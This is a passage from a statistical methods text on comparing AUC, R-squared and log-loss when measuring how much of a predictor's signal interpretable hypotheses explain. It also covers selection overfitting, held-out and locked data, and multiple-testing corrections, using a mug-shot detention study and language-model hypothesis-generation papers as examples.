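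| Measure | Guessing the average | Hypotheses | Predictor, calibrated | Predictor, top quarter at 64% | Predictor, bottom quarter at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.609 | 0.750 (44%) | 0.750 (44%) | 0.750 (44%) |
| R-squared | 0 | 0.025 | 0.140 (18%) | 0.078 (32%) | 0.138 (18%) |
| Log-loss | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.430 (18%) | 0.451 (26%) | 0.480 (64%) |
| McFadden's | 0 | 0.025 | 0.140 (18%) | 0.099 (26%) | 0.040 (64%) |
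| Cox and Snell's | 0 | 0.025 | 0.131 (19%) | 0.094 (27%) | 0.039 (64%) |
| Tjur's | 0 | 0.025 | 0.140 (18%) | 0.215 (12%) | 0.150 (17%) |

When the predictor is calibrated, coverage is 18% or 19% by every measure except AUC. The AUC share is 44%, and its square is 19%.

All three versions rank the defendants identically, so the AUC is the same for each. The exaggerated 64% lowers the predictor's R-squared by almost half, which raises the hypotheses' coverage from 18% to 32% although nobody has learned anything new about judges.

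Predicting 0.01% instead of 4% hardly affects R-squared, because the two are only about four percentage points apart. But judges detained ten people in the bottom quarter, and the log-loss for each rises from 3.2 to 9.2. These ten cases out of 1,000 raise the log-loss share from 18% to 64%. If the prediction were 0.001%, the predictor's log-loss would be worse than guessing, and coverage would be meaningless. Researchers who use log-loss should check whether a few cases determine the result.

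### Calibrating the ceiling

Tjur's R-squared goes up when the prediction for the top quarter is too high, because more of the detained defendants are in that quarter. This makes it improper, the term that *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses for a measure on which wrong probabilities can be expected to score better than the correct ones. R-squared and log-loss do not have this defect. AUC is in between, because wrong probabilities can be expected to match the correct ones but not beat them.

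The mug-shot network shows how large the effect can be in practice. The R-squared of 0.0331 comes from the regression of detention on m(x), whose slope of 0.6963 corrects the excess spread of the predictions. The regression's coefficients make it possible to work out what the network would have scored without the correction. Its R-squared would have been about 0.025, and Tjur's R-squared, which equals 0.0331 / 0.6963, would have been 0.048. With the known features' 0.0162 in the numerator, the same features and the same network give four different shares:

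| Measure of the network's performance | Known features' share |
|---|---|
| Tjur's R-squared, uncorrected predictions | 34% |
| R-squared, corrected by regression | 49% |
| R-squared, uncorrected predictions | 65% |
| AUC | 69% |

Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. There were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. They then recalibrated the model with a logistic regression of the outcome on the predicted log-odds, ln(m / (1 − m)) for a predicted probability m. The AUC stayed at 0.911, but R-squared rose from 0.469 to 0.526 and McFadden's R-squared from 0.403 to 0.456. Hypotheses with an R-squared of 0.30 on these data would have covered 64% of the original model's signal and 57% of the recalibrated model's.

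If the claim is about what can be predicted, the researcher should recalibrate the predictor before using it as the ceiling. The hypotheses are already recalibrated, because the regression that combines their scores also fits their level and spread to the outcome. But in an audit of a model in use, the auditor wants to know about poor calibration, among other things, and recalibrating would hide it.

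### Samples with different base rates

The formula for R-squared includes the base rate p, the share of positive cases, but the formula for AUC does not, so R-squared may be small simply because the outcome is rare. With normally distributed scores, an AUC of 0.625 corresponds to an R-squared of 0.048 if judges detain half of all defendants, 0.035 if they detain 23.3%, and 0.010 if they detain 5%.

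The base rate cancels out of a share if the hypotheses and the predictor are tested on the same cases. But because paying people to score photographs is expensive, a researcher might have them score a smaller sample with equal numbers of detained and released defendants. In that sample, the known features' AUC of 0.586 would correspond to an R-squared of about 0.023. Dividing this by the network's R-squared of 0.0331 from the full sample would give a share of 70% instead of 49%. The researcher can avoid the error by testing the network on the balanced sample too, or by weighting the cases back to their original proportions. AUC has an advantage when the samples differ in this way, because it does not depend on the base rate.

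### Probabilities or log-odds

When the hypotheses have to reproduce m(x) rather than predict y, the researcher can regress either the probabilities or their log-odds on the scores. On the log-odds scale, the step from 1% to 2% is about as large as the step from 33% to 50%, so R-squared on log-odds gives much more weight to differences among unlikely cases than R-squared on probabilities does.

In the invented data set, the calibrated predictor gives the four quarters probabilities of 4%, 12%, 20% and 44%. A hypothesis that picks out the top quarter explains 86% of the variance of the probabilities and 63% of the variance of the log-odds. One that picks out the bottom quarter explains 38% of the variance of the probabilities and 65% of the variance of the log-odds. The top-quarter hypothesis is therefore much better on the probability scale but slightly worse on the log-odds scale.

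*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) measured fit in log-odds. The language model GPT-6 Astra had to write down a formula for each of a set of models that predict death or dependency after a stroke, and it could only query them. The formulas reproduced the models' log-odds with an average R-squared of 0.976, but they had a median of 128 terms, so they are readable only in a loose sense. The average absolute error was 0.126 in log-odds, which is about three percentage points for a patient with a predicted risk of 50%, but only about a quarter of a point for a patient at 2%. Log-odds are a natural scale here because several of the audited models add up their terms in log-odds. But the 0.976 can't be compared with the R-squareds for m(x) in the mug-shot study, which are on the probability scale.

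When the target is y, there is a similar choice between linear and logistic regression. Ludwig and Mullainathan used linear regression, which adds up effects on the probability, whereas logistic regression adds up effects on the log-odds. The two give nearly the same predictions when signals are weak, but when signals are strong, a linear regression can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Log-loss is undefined for such predictions, so a log-loss share generally requires a logistic regression or something similar.

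### Which scale suits which claim

R-squared best suits a statement such as "these hypotheses explain half of the predictable variation". Completeness reduces to a simple ratio on this scale, and the contributions of uncorrelated hypotheses add up. AUC shares don't add up in this way. If two uncorrelated and equally strong hypotheses together reproduce a weak predictor, each covers 50% by R-squared but about 71% by AUC, so the AUC shares total 141%. Ludwig and Mullainathan's abstract attributes up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions to the face. That figure is the AUC share, but "variation" ordinarily refers to R-squared, for which they report 27%.

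AUC suits claims about ranking, such as how well a few hypotheses identify which of two defendants a judge is more likely to detain. It is also useful when only the order of the predictions is meaningful or when base rates differ between samples. But *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* warns that AUC may barely rise when a researcher adds a useful variable to an already good model. A small gain in AUC over a strong baseline of known variables is therefore weak evidence that a hypothesis adds nothing.

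Log-loss is appropriate when the exact probabilities matter, especially close to 0 or 1. An insurer, for instance, may care a great deal whether a risk is 0.1% or 1%, but that difference barely affects R-squared. Accuracy and F1 scores also depend on the cut-off that turns a probability into a yes or no, so they suit only claims about decisions made at that cut-off.

The AUC share is usually the largest of the three, so a researcher who tries several scales and reports the most favourable will usually choose AUC. Publishing the nine raw values (AUC, R-squared and log-loss for each of the baseline, the hypotheses and the predictor) lets readers calculate whichever share they need.

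## Why must hypotheses be judged on data that did not produce them?

Despite a sensible baseline, ceiling and scale, the share of signal that hypotheses appear to explain can be far too high if the researcher measures it on the same cases that suggested the hypotheses. With enough candidates, some will fit those cases by luck, even if all of them are worthless.

### Twenty hypotheses made of noise

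Suppose a researcher has 500 cases and 1,000 hypotheses that are unrelated to the outcome and to each other. The researcher scores every case on every hypothesis, keeps the 20 hypotheses whose scores correlate most strongly with the outcome, positively or negatively, and regresses the outcome on those 20.

The correlation r between an unrelated hypothesis and the outcome is zero in the long run, but in a sample of n cases it has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. So z = r√n roughly follows a standard normal distribution, and the hypothesis on its own has an in-sample R-squared of r² = z²/n. Over all 1,000 hypotheses, z² averages 1. The 20 survivors are the most extreme 2%, those with z above 2.33 or below −2.33, and their average z² is

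1 + 2.33 × φ(2.33) / 0.01 ≈ 7.2

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve (0.0267 at 2.33), and 0.01 is the chance of a z above 2.33. Adding up the survivors' separate R-squareds gives

S = 20 × 7.2 / 500 ≈ 0.29

The regression on all 20 does not quite reach this sum. Every survivor happens to line up with the same outcome in the same cases, so the survivors overlap a little in this sample. With k variables in the regression,

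R-squared ≈ T / (1 + T), where T = S × n / (n − k)

which comes to 0.23. The researcher seems to have explained almost a quarter of the variance with nothing.

Adjusted R-squared is the usual protection against having too many variables. It multiplies the unexplained share, 1 − R-squared, by (n − 1) / (n − k − 1). But k is 20 here, the number of variables in the final regression, and the 980 discarded hypotheses appear nowhere in the formula. The adjustment therefore lowers 0.23 only to 0.20. (It would lower even the simple sum of 0.29 only to 0.26.)

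The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of candidates, always with 500 cases and 20 survivors.

| Candidates | Average z² of the 20 survivors | Sum of separate R-squareds | R-squared of the regression | Adjusted R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 11.4 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

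With only 20 candidates there is no selection, and the adjustment works perfectly. Everything else in the last column comes from selection.

The apparent fit disappears on 500 new cases. If the researcher keeps the old weights, R-squared will be about −0.2, which is worse than guessing the average. Fitting new weights will give an R-squared of about 0.04 and an adjusted R-squared of about zero.

David Freedman described this problem, now known as Freedman's paradox, in *A Note on Screening Regression Equations* (1983). He generated 100 rows of pure noise and regressed one column on 50 others. R-squared was 0.50, but a standard significance test correctly showed no significant relationship. He then kept the 15 variables that looked most promising and reran the regression on the same data. R-squared fell to 0.36, but the regression was now highly significant on the same test. Dropping variables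 had, by itself, raised adjusted R-squared from about zero to about 0.25.

A larger sample reduces the inflation, but a weak signal requires a very large one. The mug-shot network has an R-squared of 0.0331 on judges' decisions across 9,604 photographs. If someone picked the best 20 of 1,000 worthless hypotheses and tested them on those same photographs, their R-squared would be about 20 × 7.2 / 9,604, or 0.015. That is 45% of the network's performance, close to the 49% that the real known features reach.

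### Where the same cases get used twice

Selection is the most obvious place where test cases can influence the result, but there are at least five others.

| Step | What happens if the test cases take part |
|---|---|
| Training the predictor | The predictor partly memorises them, which raises the ceiling and lowers the share |
| Finding hypotheses | People or language models describe quirks of these particular cases |
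| Selecting hypotheses | The luckiest candidates survive |
| Choosing how many to keep | In-sample R-squared never falls when a hypothesis is added, so the list grows too long |
| Revising prompts or instructions | Every revision made after seeing the results is another round of selection |
| Fitting weights | Each weight adds about 1/n to R-squared by chance |

People can overfit while forming a hypothesis, before they calculate any correlation. Ludwig and Mullainathan give the example of cases described by a long list of yes-or-no features, only one of which determines the outcome. Someone who compares one positive case with one negative case will see differences in about half of the features and will probably pick an irrelevant one as the explanation. More cases make such mistakes rarer, but a person could notice a very large number of features in a face.

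Showing participants altered synthetic faces instead of real ones also prevents quirks of a few real defendants from misleading them, because they describe what the network has learned from more than 20,000 photographs. They may still describe a pattern that the network picked up by chance, and only new photographs can reveal that it did.

Fitting the weights on the test data usually biases the result least. In the 2023 working paper of the mug-shot study, Ludwig and Mullainathan combined the network with the model based on case records, and used the same 9,604 cases to estimate the mixing weight and to measure the result. When they instead estimated the weight on 30% of these cases and tested on the other 70%, the results were very similar. A single weight should add only about 0.0001 to an R-squared of 0.11. Adjusted R-squared can correct for this kind of reuse because its formula includes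 the number of weights.

Using a test set to select hypotheses can also bias the results. Dell and Rambachan point out that researchers often pick the best performers on the test set for further study, and that their measured performance is then too high. Suppose 20 hypotheses all have a true correlation of 0.10 with expected inflation, and a researcher tests them on the 589 held-out survey answers. Each measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.04, and the highest of 20 independent measurements is on average 1.87 standard errors too high. The highest measured correlation will therefore be about 0.18, which makes that hypothesis's R-squared look three times as large as it is. If the researcher reports all 20, the results as a group don't have this bias.

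### When the two halves of the share come from different cases

Coverage is the performance of the hypotheses divided by that of the predictor, and either can be overestimated on the data used to develop them. Suppose the hypotheses have an R-squared of 0.02 on new cases and the predictor has 0.04, so the correct share is 50%. On the cases used to develop them, the hypotheses reach 0.03 and the predictor, which has far more parameters to fit, reaches 0.20, giving a share of only 15%.

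| | Predictor on new cases (0.04) | Predictor on its training cases (0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses on new cases (0.02) | 50% | 10% |
| Hypotheses on the cases that produced them (0.03) | 75% | 15% |

Dividing the hypotheses' in-sample R-squared by the predictor's held-out R-squared makes the share too high, sometimes above 100%. The 20 noise hypotheses had an in-sample R-squared of 0.23, so they would appear to explain 115% of a predictor whose held-out R-squared is 0.20. The share is too low if the hypotheses' R-squared is held-out and the predictor's is in-sample. Using in-sample values for both does not cancel the error, because a flexible predictor usually overfits much more than a regression on a few hypotheses.

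Researchers can easily mix the two by accident. They might take the predictor's test performance from the article that introduced it and calculate the hypotheses' performance on whichever cases already have human scores. If those cases also helped to produce the hypotheses, the result belongs in the lower left of the table.

When the hypotheses have to reproduce m(x) instead of y, the ceiling is always 1, but the explained share still depends on which cases are used. A network's output on its training photographs partly repeats what judges happened to decide about those defendants. No readable hypothesis can reproduce this memorised part, so the explained share will be lower than on new photographs.

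The safest rule is to settle everything on the development data, then measure the baseline, the hypotheses and the predictor on the same new cases. For the econometrics abstracts, Modarressi and colleagues learned the constant guess, the theme weights and the direct classification from the training half only, then compared all three on the other half.

### A locked data set

A single held-out set is not enough if the researchers keep looking at it. Ludwig and Mullainathan ran many models while writing their article and saw the validation results each time. They worried that these results might overstate their findings, a problem they call "researcher overfitting". Even an honest researcher who keeps improving a procedure until the results look good is selecting on the validation set.

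This matters more when researchers make more attempts and when the results of those attempts vary more. Suppose researchers try 20 equally good ways of measuring grooming and heavy-facedness. The two features have an R-squared of 0.0061 on judges' decisions, with a standard error of roughly 0.0016 on 9,604 cases. If the 20 attempts had independent errors, the best would reach about 0.009, raising the features' share of the network's R-squared from 18% to about 28%. In practice the increase would be smaller, because attempts tested on the same photographs have similar errors.

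Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore divided their cases into three parts:

| Part | Cases | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 22,696 | Training the network |
| Validation set | 9,604 | Results in the main text |
| Locked set | 19,009 | One final check |

They opened the locked set only after the journal had accepted the article, when neither they nor the referees could react to the results. They then repeated the main analyses and put the new tables in the online appendix. A few of the coefficients relating the network's predictions to factors known from earlier research had changed. The findings about the importance of the defendant's appearance, and about grooming and heavy-facedness, were similar, which makes it unlikely that the two features are products of repeated testing. But the "22% of m(x)" figure for known features depends on the relationships that changed, so it is probably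 less stable than the claim that the two new features matter.

### Letting someone else keep the data

The locked set worked because two researchers kept their own rule not to open it early. Modarressi and colleagues propose that a third party hold the locked data instead. The researchers first receive only the training data, which they can use freely to try out prompts and choose themes. The third party releases the remaining data only after the researchers commit to a final list of themes, and it certifies the results.

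The more common safeguard is a pre-analysis plan, in which researchers register every step before they see any data. Modarressi and colleagues argue that such plans work poorly with language models. The same prompt can produce different themes on different days, because the developer has changed the model or its output is partly random, so registering the prompt doesn't determine the hypotheses in advance. A strict plan would also prevent researchers from correcting obvious problems. If a language model compares texts by people who did and did not attend a job-training programme, it may propose "mentions attending a training programme" as a theme. This is true but useless, and researchers should be free to delete it.

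Under sequential access, researchers can safely drop, reword or add themes for any reason, including a hunch, as long as they do so before the final data become available. Dell and Rambachan point out that it does not matter how hypotheses came about if the process that generates them never uses the test set.

However, estimating the ceiling may require the held-out texts. In the study of abstracts, the language model received the labelled training abstracts and the unlabelled test abstracts in a single prompt. People must also read the test abstracts to score them for the themes. Modarressi and colleagues suggest an intermediate step: the third party releases the texts without their labels, the researchers register the model's predictions, and the third party then releases the labels. The human scores should also be final before the labels are released, since a scorer who knows the labels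 might adjust the scores to fit them.

Researchers who study text had adopted part of this approach earlier. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) describes a workflow by Naoki Egami and co-authors, who build the codebook (the rules for turning a text into a few variables) on one sample and estimate effects on another. The paper's own method searches a class of scoring functions for the one whose scores differ most between treated and untreated texts. Choosing the function and measuring the difference on the same texts will overstate the difference, for the same reason that the correlations of the 20 noise hypotheses were too large.

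### The price of holding data back

Cases in the test set cannot be used to discover hypotheses. The mug-shot study trained its network on only 44% of the available cases.

Holding out half the data can make a good hypothesis much harder to find. Suppose that one of the 1,000 candidates in the noise example is a good hypothesis, with a true correlation of 0.12. With all 500 cases, its expected z is 2.7, and it has about a 64% chance of making the top 20. With 250 cases, the expected z is 1.9 and the chance falls to about 33%. The held-out share is then a valid estimate for the list that the researcher found, but it understates what the same procedure would have found with all the data. Dell and Rambachan raise this as an open question about the whole approach, since the split that prevents false discoveries may also make the hypotheses less complete.

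Researchers can reduce the data lost to splitting by learning as much as possible from cases without outcomes. A sparse autoencoder, the method that turned the inflation answers into candidate features, needs only the texts. Outcomes are needed only to choose among these features. Researchers with a million case notes, of which only a few thousand are linked to decisions, could use all the notes to build candidate features and split only the linked ones between choosing features and testing them.

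Another option is to use a model that needs few examples because it has already been trained on a lot of text. With 100 training abstracts, Modarressi and colleagues got themes with 93% coverage from a language model. A supervised topic model, which has to learn from the abstracts alone which words belong together, reached 13% coverage. It classified 73% of the test abstracts correctly, compared with 71% for guessing the same class every time. However, the language model's own training data may have included the test data, and no split by the researcher can undo that.

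### Cross-validation when the hypotheses change

Cross-validation, which Fudenberg and colleagues used for their lookup tables, usually avoids the waste of a single split by rotating the test set. If the data are split into five parts, each part is the test set in one of five rounds, so every case is used for both discovery and testing. This works well for a model with fixed variables.

Five-fold cross-validation is awkward with readable hypotheses because each round may produce a different list. The first might yield "well-groomed", the second "tidy hair" and "looks tired", and the third something about clothing. The average of the five shares estimates how much the procedure typically explains when it has four fifths of the data, not how much any one list explains. Dell and Rambachan define this average over repeated samples as the completeness of the procedure, to distinguish it from the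 completeness of one set of hypotheses. It is the right number for comparing two methods of generating hypotheses, but a researcher who wants to publish a claim about grooming needs to test that claim separately.

Each round of cross-validation has to repeat the entire search for hypotheses, not just the regression that combines them. If the search is run only once, on all the data, the test cases have already helped to choose the hypotheses. In the noise example, ten-fold cross-validation of the regression alone would still give an R-squared of about 0.16 for 20 worthless hypotheses.

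Repeating the search with people is expensive, and each round needs new people who know nothing of the other rounds. A participant or researcher who discovered grooming in the first round will remember it in the second, when some of the cases that suggested it have become test cases. Language models are easier to use because a new session retains nothing from the previous one, but the researcher who writes the prompts still remembers the earlier rounds.

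As of 2026, there is no accepted solution. Dell and Rambachan note that all the results in their lecture come from a single split, and they list data reuse and cross-validation as open problems. A workable compromise is to cross-validate the full procedure on the development data, which shows how much the share varies and which hypotheses recur. The researcher can then run the procedure once more on all the development data and test the resulting hypotheses on a locked set. The locked data can't be used to develop hypotheses, but the published share is measured for the same hypotheses that are published.

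### Splitting by person, time and source

A random split can put closely related cases in both the training and test sets. The original mug-shot data contained 81,166 arrests of 42,353 people, or almost two arrests per person. If one photograph of a defendant were in the training set and another in the test set, the network could recognise the face and predict the same decision as before. Judges often treat the same person similarly, so this would inflate the network's test performance even if it had learned nothing general about faces. A few ratings for grooming and heavy-facedness can't identify a person, so the hypotheses would gain much less, and the estimated share of the network's signal that they explain would be too low.

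Ludwig and Mullainathan avoided this by assigning people, rather than arrests, to the sets. The same applies to other kinds of repetition. A child protection agency may have many notes by the same investigator, who always uses the same phrases. If the claim is meant to hold for other investigators, each investigator's notes should all be on the same side of the split.

A split by time tests whether a pattern lasts. The locked set contains 14,250 cases from the same period as the training data and 4,759 from the following six months. The later cases are noticeably different:

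| | Same period, new people | Following six months |
|---|---|---|
| Judge detained the defendant | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Any prior conviction | 45.2% | 34.4% |
| Felony charge | 41.0% | 37.0% |

Even if the network ranks defendants equally well in both periods, the lower detention rate reduces its R-squared by about a quarter. A share calculated entirely within one period should change little, because the base rate largely cancels.

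If the baseline is a constant guess taken from the training data, it will be about 23% for defendants whose detention rate is 15%. The resulting extra squared error is 0.081², or about 0.0066, which is 5% of the variance of the later decisions and more than the network's whole R-squared. A model could therefore appear to have found a strong signal just by predicting a lower average. To test the hypotheses separately from the change in the average detention rate, the researcher should adjust the average prediction of the baseline, the hypotheses and the predictor to the new period. To test the forecasts as an agency would have used them, the researcher should leave all three averages unadjusted.

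Splitting by source means holding out all the data from one court, hospital or website for testing. The mug shots all come from one county and share a format and a grey background, so the locked set can't show whether judges elsewhere respond to grooming, or whether the network would work on another county's photographs. A researcher with data from ten courts could develop the hypotheses on nine and test them on the tenth. The hypotheses may well explain a smaller share of the predictor's signal there, but the predictor may also do worse, so the raw performance of both is worth reporting along with the ratio.

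### What held-out data cannot detect

A held-out test protects against patterns that exist only in the development data, but not against misleading patterns that hold throughout the collection. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention a data set in which every dog was photographed outdoors and every cat indoors. A model that uses only the background will do very well on held-out photographs from the same collection, and so will the hypothesis "there is grass in the picture". Photographs from elsewhere are needed to reveal the mistake.

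The test cannot show what causes the outcome either. Well-groomed defendants may differ from others in ways that a judge notices in court but a photograph does not record. If so, grooming will predict detention just as well in a locked set as in the training data. Ludwig and Mullainathan came closer to a causal test by showing people randomly altered faces and asking them to make hypothetical detention decisions. They were more likely to detain defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. This shows that such features can influence decisions, though the participants weren't judges.

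A held-out correlation also doesn't prove that a hypothesis has the right name. Modarressi and colleagues imagine a language model that is meant to detect whether texts talk about cars, but also scores texts that mention boats as positive. If two groups of texts differ only in how often they mention boats, the scores will separate the groups on any number of new texts, and the researcher will confidently report a difference about cars.

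## How many hypotheses pass by chance, and does correcting for this fix the share?

Held-out data make the test of each hypothesis fair, but some worthless hypotheses will still pass by chance. The usual test produces a p-value, which is the probability that a worthless hypothesis would show a relationship at least as strong as the observed one. If researchers accept every hypothesis with a p-value below 0.05, about 50 out of 1,000 worthless ones will pass. Statistical corrections can limit these false discoveries, which helps researchers decide which hypotheses to believe. But the hypotheses that survive correction usually give a poor estimate of how much of the predictor's signal readable hypotheses explain.

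### Two error rates and two corrections

The family-wise error rate is the probability that at least one worthless hypothesis passes. For 20 independent, worthless hypotheses and a threshold of 0.05, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, m. Each worthless hypothesis then passes with probability at most 0.05 / m, so the probability that any passes is at most 0.05, regardless of how the hypotheses are correlated.

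The false discovery rate is the expected share of worthless hypotheses among those that pass. To keep it below a chosen level q, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p-value at rank k ≤ k × q / m

It keeps that hypothesis and all those ranked before it. A cut-off of t lets through at most about m × t worthless hypotheses, so if k hypotheses pass in total, the false share is at most about m × t / k. Requiring this share to be below q gives the rule.

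The table applies both corrections to ten invented p-values at the 5% level.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.200 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
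| 9 | 0.450 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

Seven hypotheses pass without a correction, two with Bonferroni and five with Benjamini-Hochberg. The third-smallest p-value, 0.017, is above its own Benjamini-Hochberg limit, but that hypothesis still passes because the fifth-smallest p-value is below its limit.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure passes more hypotheses than the Bonferroni correction, but its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively correlated in a certain way. It also limits only the average share of false positives among the hypotheses that pass, so the share in any one study can be much higher.

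### From 3,296 hypotheses to 13

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, built a system that describes how two collections of texts differ. It produced 3,296 hypotheses from 675 pairs of collections, such as speeches about immigrants by Obama and by Trump. The article presents 13 of these hypotheses after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but the correction removed only eight of the others.

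For each pair, GPT-3 read samples from one half of the texts and proposed 60 hypotheses, such as "mentions lack of legroom" for reviews of a low-cost airline. A smaller language model scored the texts in the same half, and the system dropped every hypothesis with a p-value above 0.001. This left the 3,296 hypotheses.

Having people check all the hypotheses would have cost too much, so Zhong and colleagues picked 21 by hand. They wanted ones that were relevant, representative of practical uses, easy for non-experts to judge, and likely to reach a small p-value with fewer than 200 texts. Paid online workers scored these on texts from the other half, and 13 passed at a false discovery rate of 10%.

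Nobody tested the other 3,275 in this way. The 21 were picked partly because they seemed likely to succeed, so their pass rate of 13 out of 21 is weak evidence about the rest. It was right to correct for 21 tests instead of 3,296, because the choice of the 21 did not depend on the workers' scores.

The published p-values suggest that the final count should be 12. The largest of the 13 is 0.0703, which is above the limit at rank 13 of 13 × 0.10 / 21, or 0.062. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level would have kept seven.

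### Counting significant hypotheses in HypotheSAEs

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by how many significant hypotheses each produces. Its own method, HypotheSAEs, trains a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings, uses a lasso to select 20 features that predict the outcome, and has GPT-4o name them. The paper tests it on three outcomes: which of two headlines got more clicks, the star ratings of Yelp restaurant reviews, and the party of speakers in the US Congress.

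A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, scores each held-out text yes or no on all 20 hypotheses. One regression then predicts the outcome from all 20 scores together. A hypothesis counts as significant if the p-value for its weight is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025. It passes only if it adds predictive information beyond the other 19, so two paraphrases of one idea may both fail even though each predicts well alone.

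Across the three data sets, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs passed, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. If all 60 had been worthless, the expected number would have been 0.15, so chance contributes almost nothing to these counts. But the counts are a poor guide to predictive performance, which Movva and colleagues calculate from all 20 hypotheses, including those that are not significant:

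| Method | Congress: significant | Congress: AUC | Yelp: significant | Yelp: R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 0.702 | 15 | 0.755 |
| BERTopic (names clusters of texts) | 10 | 0.636 | 12 | 0.647 |
| NLParam (names units of a small neural network) | 8 | 0.650 | 11 | 0.583 |
| HypoGeniC (asks a language model directly) | 5 | 0.675 | 12 | 0.775 |

On the Congress speeches, ranking the three rival methods by AUC reverses their ranking by number of significant hypotheses. On Yelp, HypoGeniC has fewer significant hypotheses than HypotheSAEs but a higher R-squared. One of HypoGeniC's hypotheses, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", has an R-squared of 0.67 by itself, 86% of the R-squared for all 20 together. Movva and colleagues point out that it nearly restates the rating. By contrast, NLParam's "comments on portion size" is significant in the joint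 regression, but its own R-squared rounds to zero.

### Testing thousands of concepts at once

Carlson's *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025 working paper, revised September 2026) tests thousands of machine-derived concepts without first selecting a few that predict well. The concepts are features of a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had already trained on a language model's internal activity. Each concept is either present in a text or absent, and Carlson tests whether it is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as answers from people who received some information and answers from people who did not. A language model names only the concepts that pass, and Carlson uses held-out texts to measure how well each name predicts where the concept occurs.

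With this many tests, a correction is essential. Suppose an experiment affects 100 of 10,000 concepts. Even if the tests find all 100, 495 of the other 9,900 will also pass at a threshold of 0.05, so 83% of the 595 discoveries will be false. A Bonferroni correction would prevent this, but its threshold of 0.000005 would also miss many real effects.

Carlson instead limits the probability of making k or more false discoveries. With k = 5 and a 5% limit, a researcher can be 95% confident that at most four discoveries are false. To find the cut-off, the procedure simulates test results as if no concept had an effect. For each case, it multiplies every concept's deviation from the average by the same random number. It then recalculates all the test statistics and records the fifth largest. After many repetitions, it sets the cut-off at the value that only 5% of the recorded statistics exceed.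 Using the same random number for all of a case's concepts preserves the correlations between them, whereas Bonferroni has to allow for the worst possible correlations.

The guarantee holds only if the concepts come from somewhere other than the data under study and the cases are independent draws from one population. Extreme values must also be rare, every concept must vary, and k must be small. The guarantee also requires a large sample. With n cases and p concepts, log⁵(pn) / n must approach zero as the sample grows. For 758 cases and 5,420 concepts, this ratio is about 1,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work well at that size, but the theory alone gives little evidence that it does. Carlson recommends placebo tests, in which researchers assign cases to groups at random and check that few concepts pass.

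Carlson reanalysed four economic experiments:

| Experiment | Cases | Concepts | Discoveries, k = 1 | Discoveries, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert's explanation of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Reading a news article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Judging why someone opposed defunding the police | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Writing an email with or without ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

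Setting k = 1 gives the ordinary family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction finds 97 concepts in the first experiment and, in the second, the same three as setting k = 1, so most of the gain comes from allowing a few errors.

In the first experiment, by Peter Andre and his co-authors, participants read that pent-up demand after the pandemic had caused inflation. The reanalysis confirms the original finding that they then mentioned demand more often. It also finds more mentions of greed and of Biden taking office, which the hand coding had missed, and fewer mentions of the war in Ukraine. In the email experiment, ChatGPT increased reassuring language and reduced exclamation marks. The 128 discoveries represent far fewer than 128 distinct ideas, since three concepts pick up the same phrase, "I hope this email finds you well".

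### Why significant hypotheses alone give the wrong share

Whether a hypothesis is significant depends heavily on the number of cases. In a sample of n cases, a hypothesis with a small R-squared has a typical test statistic of about √(n × R-squared). With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the statistic has to exceed 3.02. In the 9,604 validation photographs of the mug-shot study, an R-squared of about 0.001, or 3% of the network's, would typically be enough for significance. With 500 photographs, the R-squared would have to be about 0.018, or 55% of the network's. The true coverage of a fixed list of hypotheses is the same in both cases, although the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of it.

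Keeping only the significant hypotheses can push the estimate in either direction. Suppose a predictor has an R-squared of 0.08 on new cases, and a researcher has 200 uncorrelated hypotheses. Twenty of them are true, with an R-squared of 0.002 each, and the other 180 are worthless. The full list therefore has an R-squared of 0.04, which is a coverage of 50%. The researcher tests each hypothesis separately on 2,000 cases and calculates coverage from the adjusted R-squared of those that pass. On average, the results are approximately:

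| Hypotheses kept | Number kept | Coverage on the same 2,000 cases | Coverage on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| p-value below 0.05 | 19 | 70% | 26% |
| Significant after Bonferroni | 1 | 10% | 2% |

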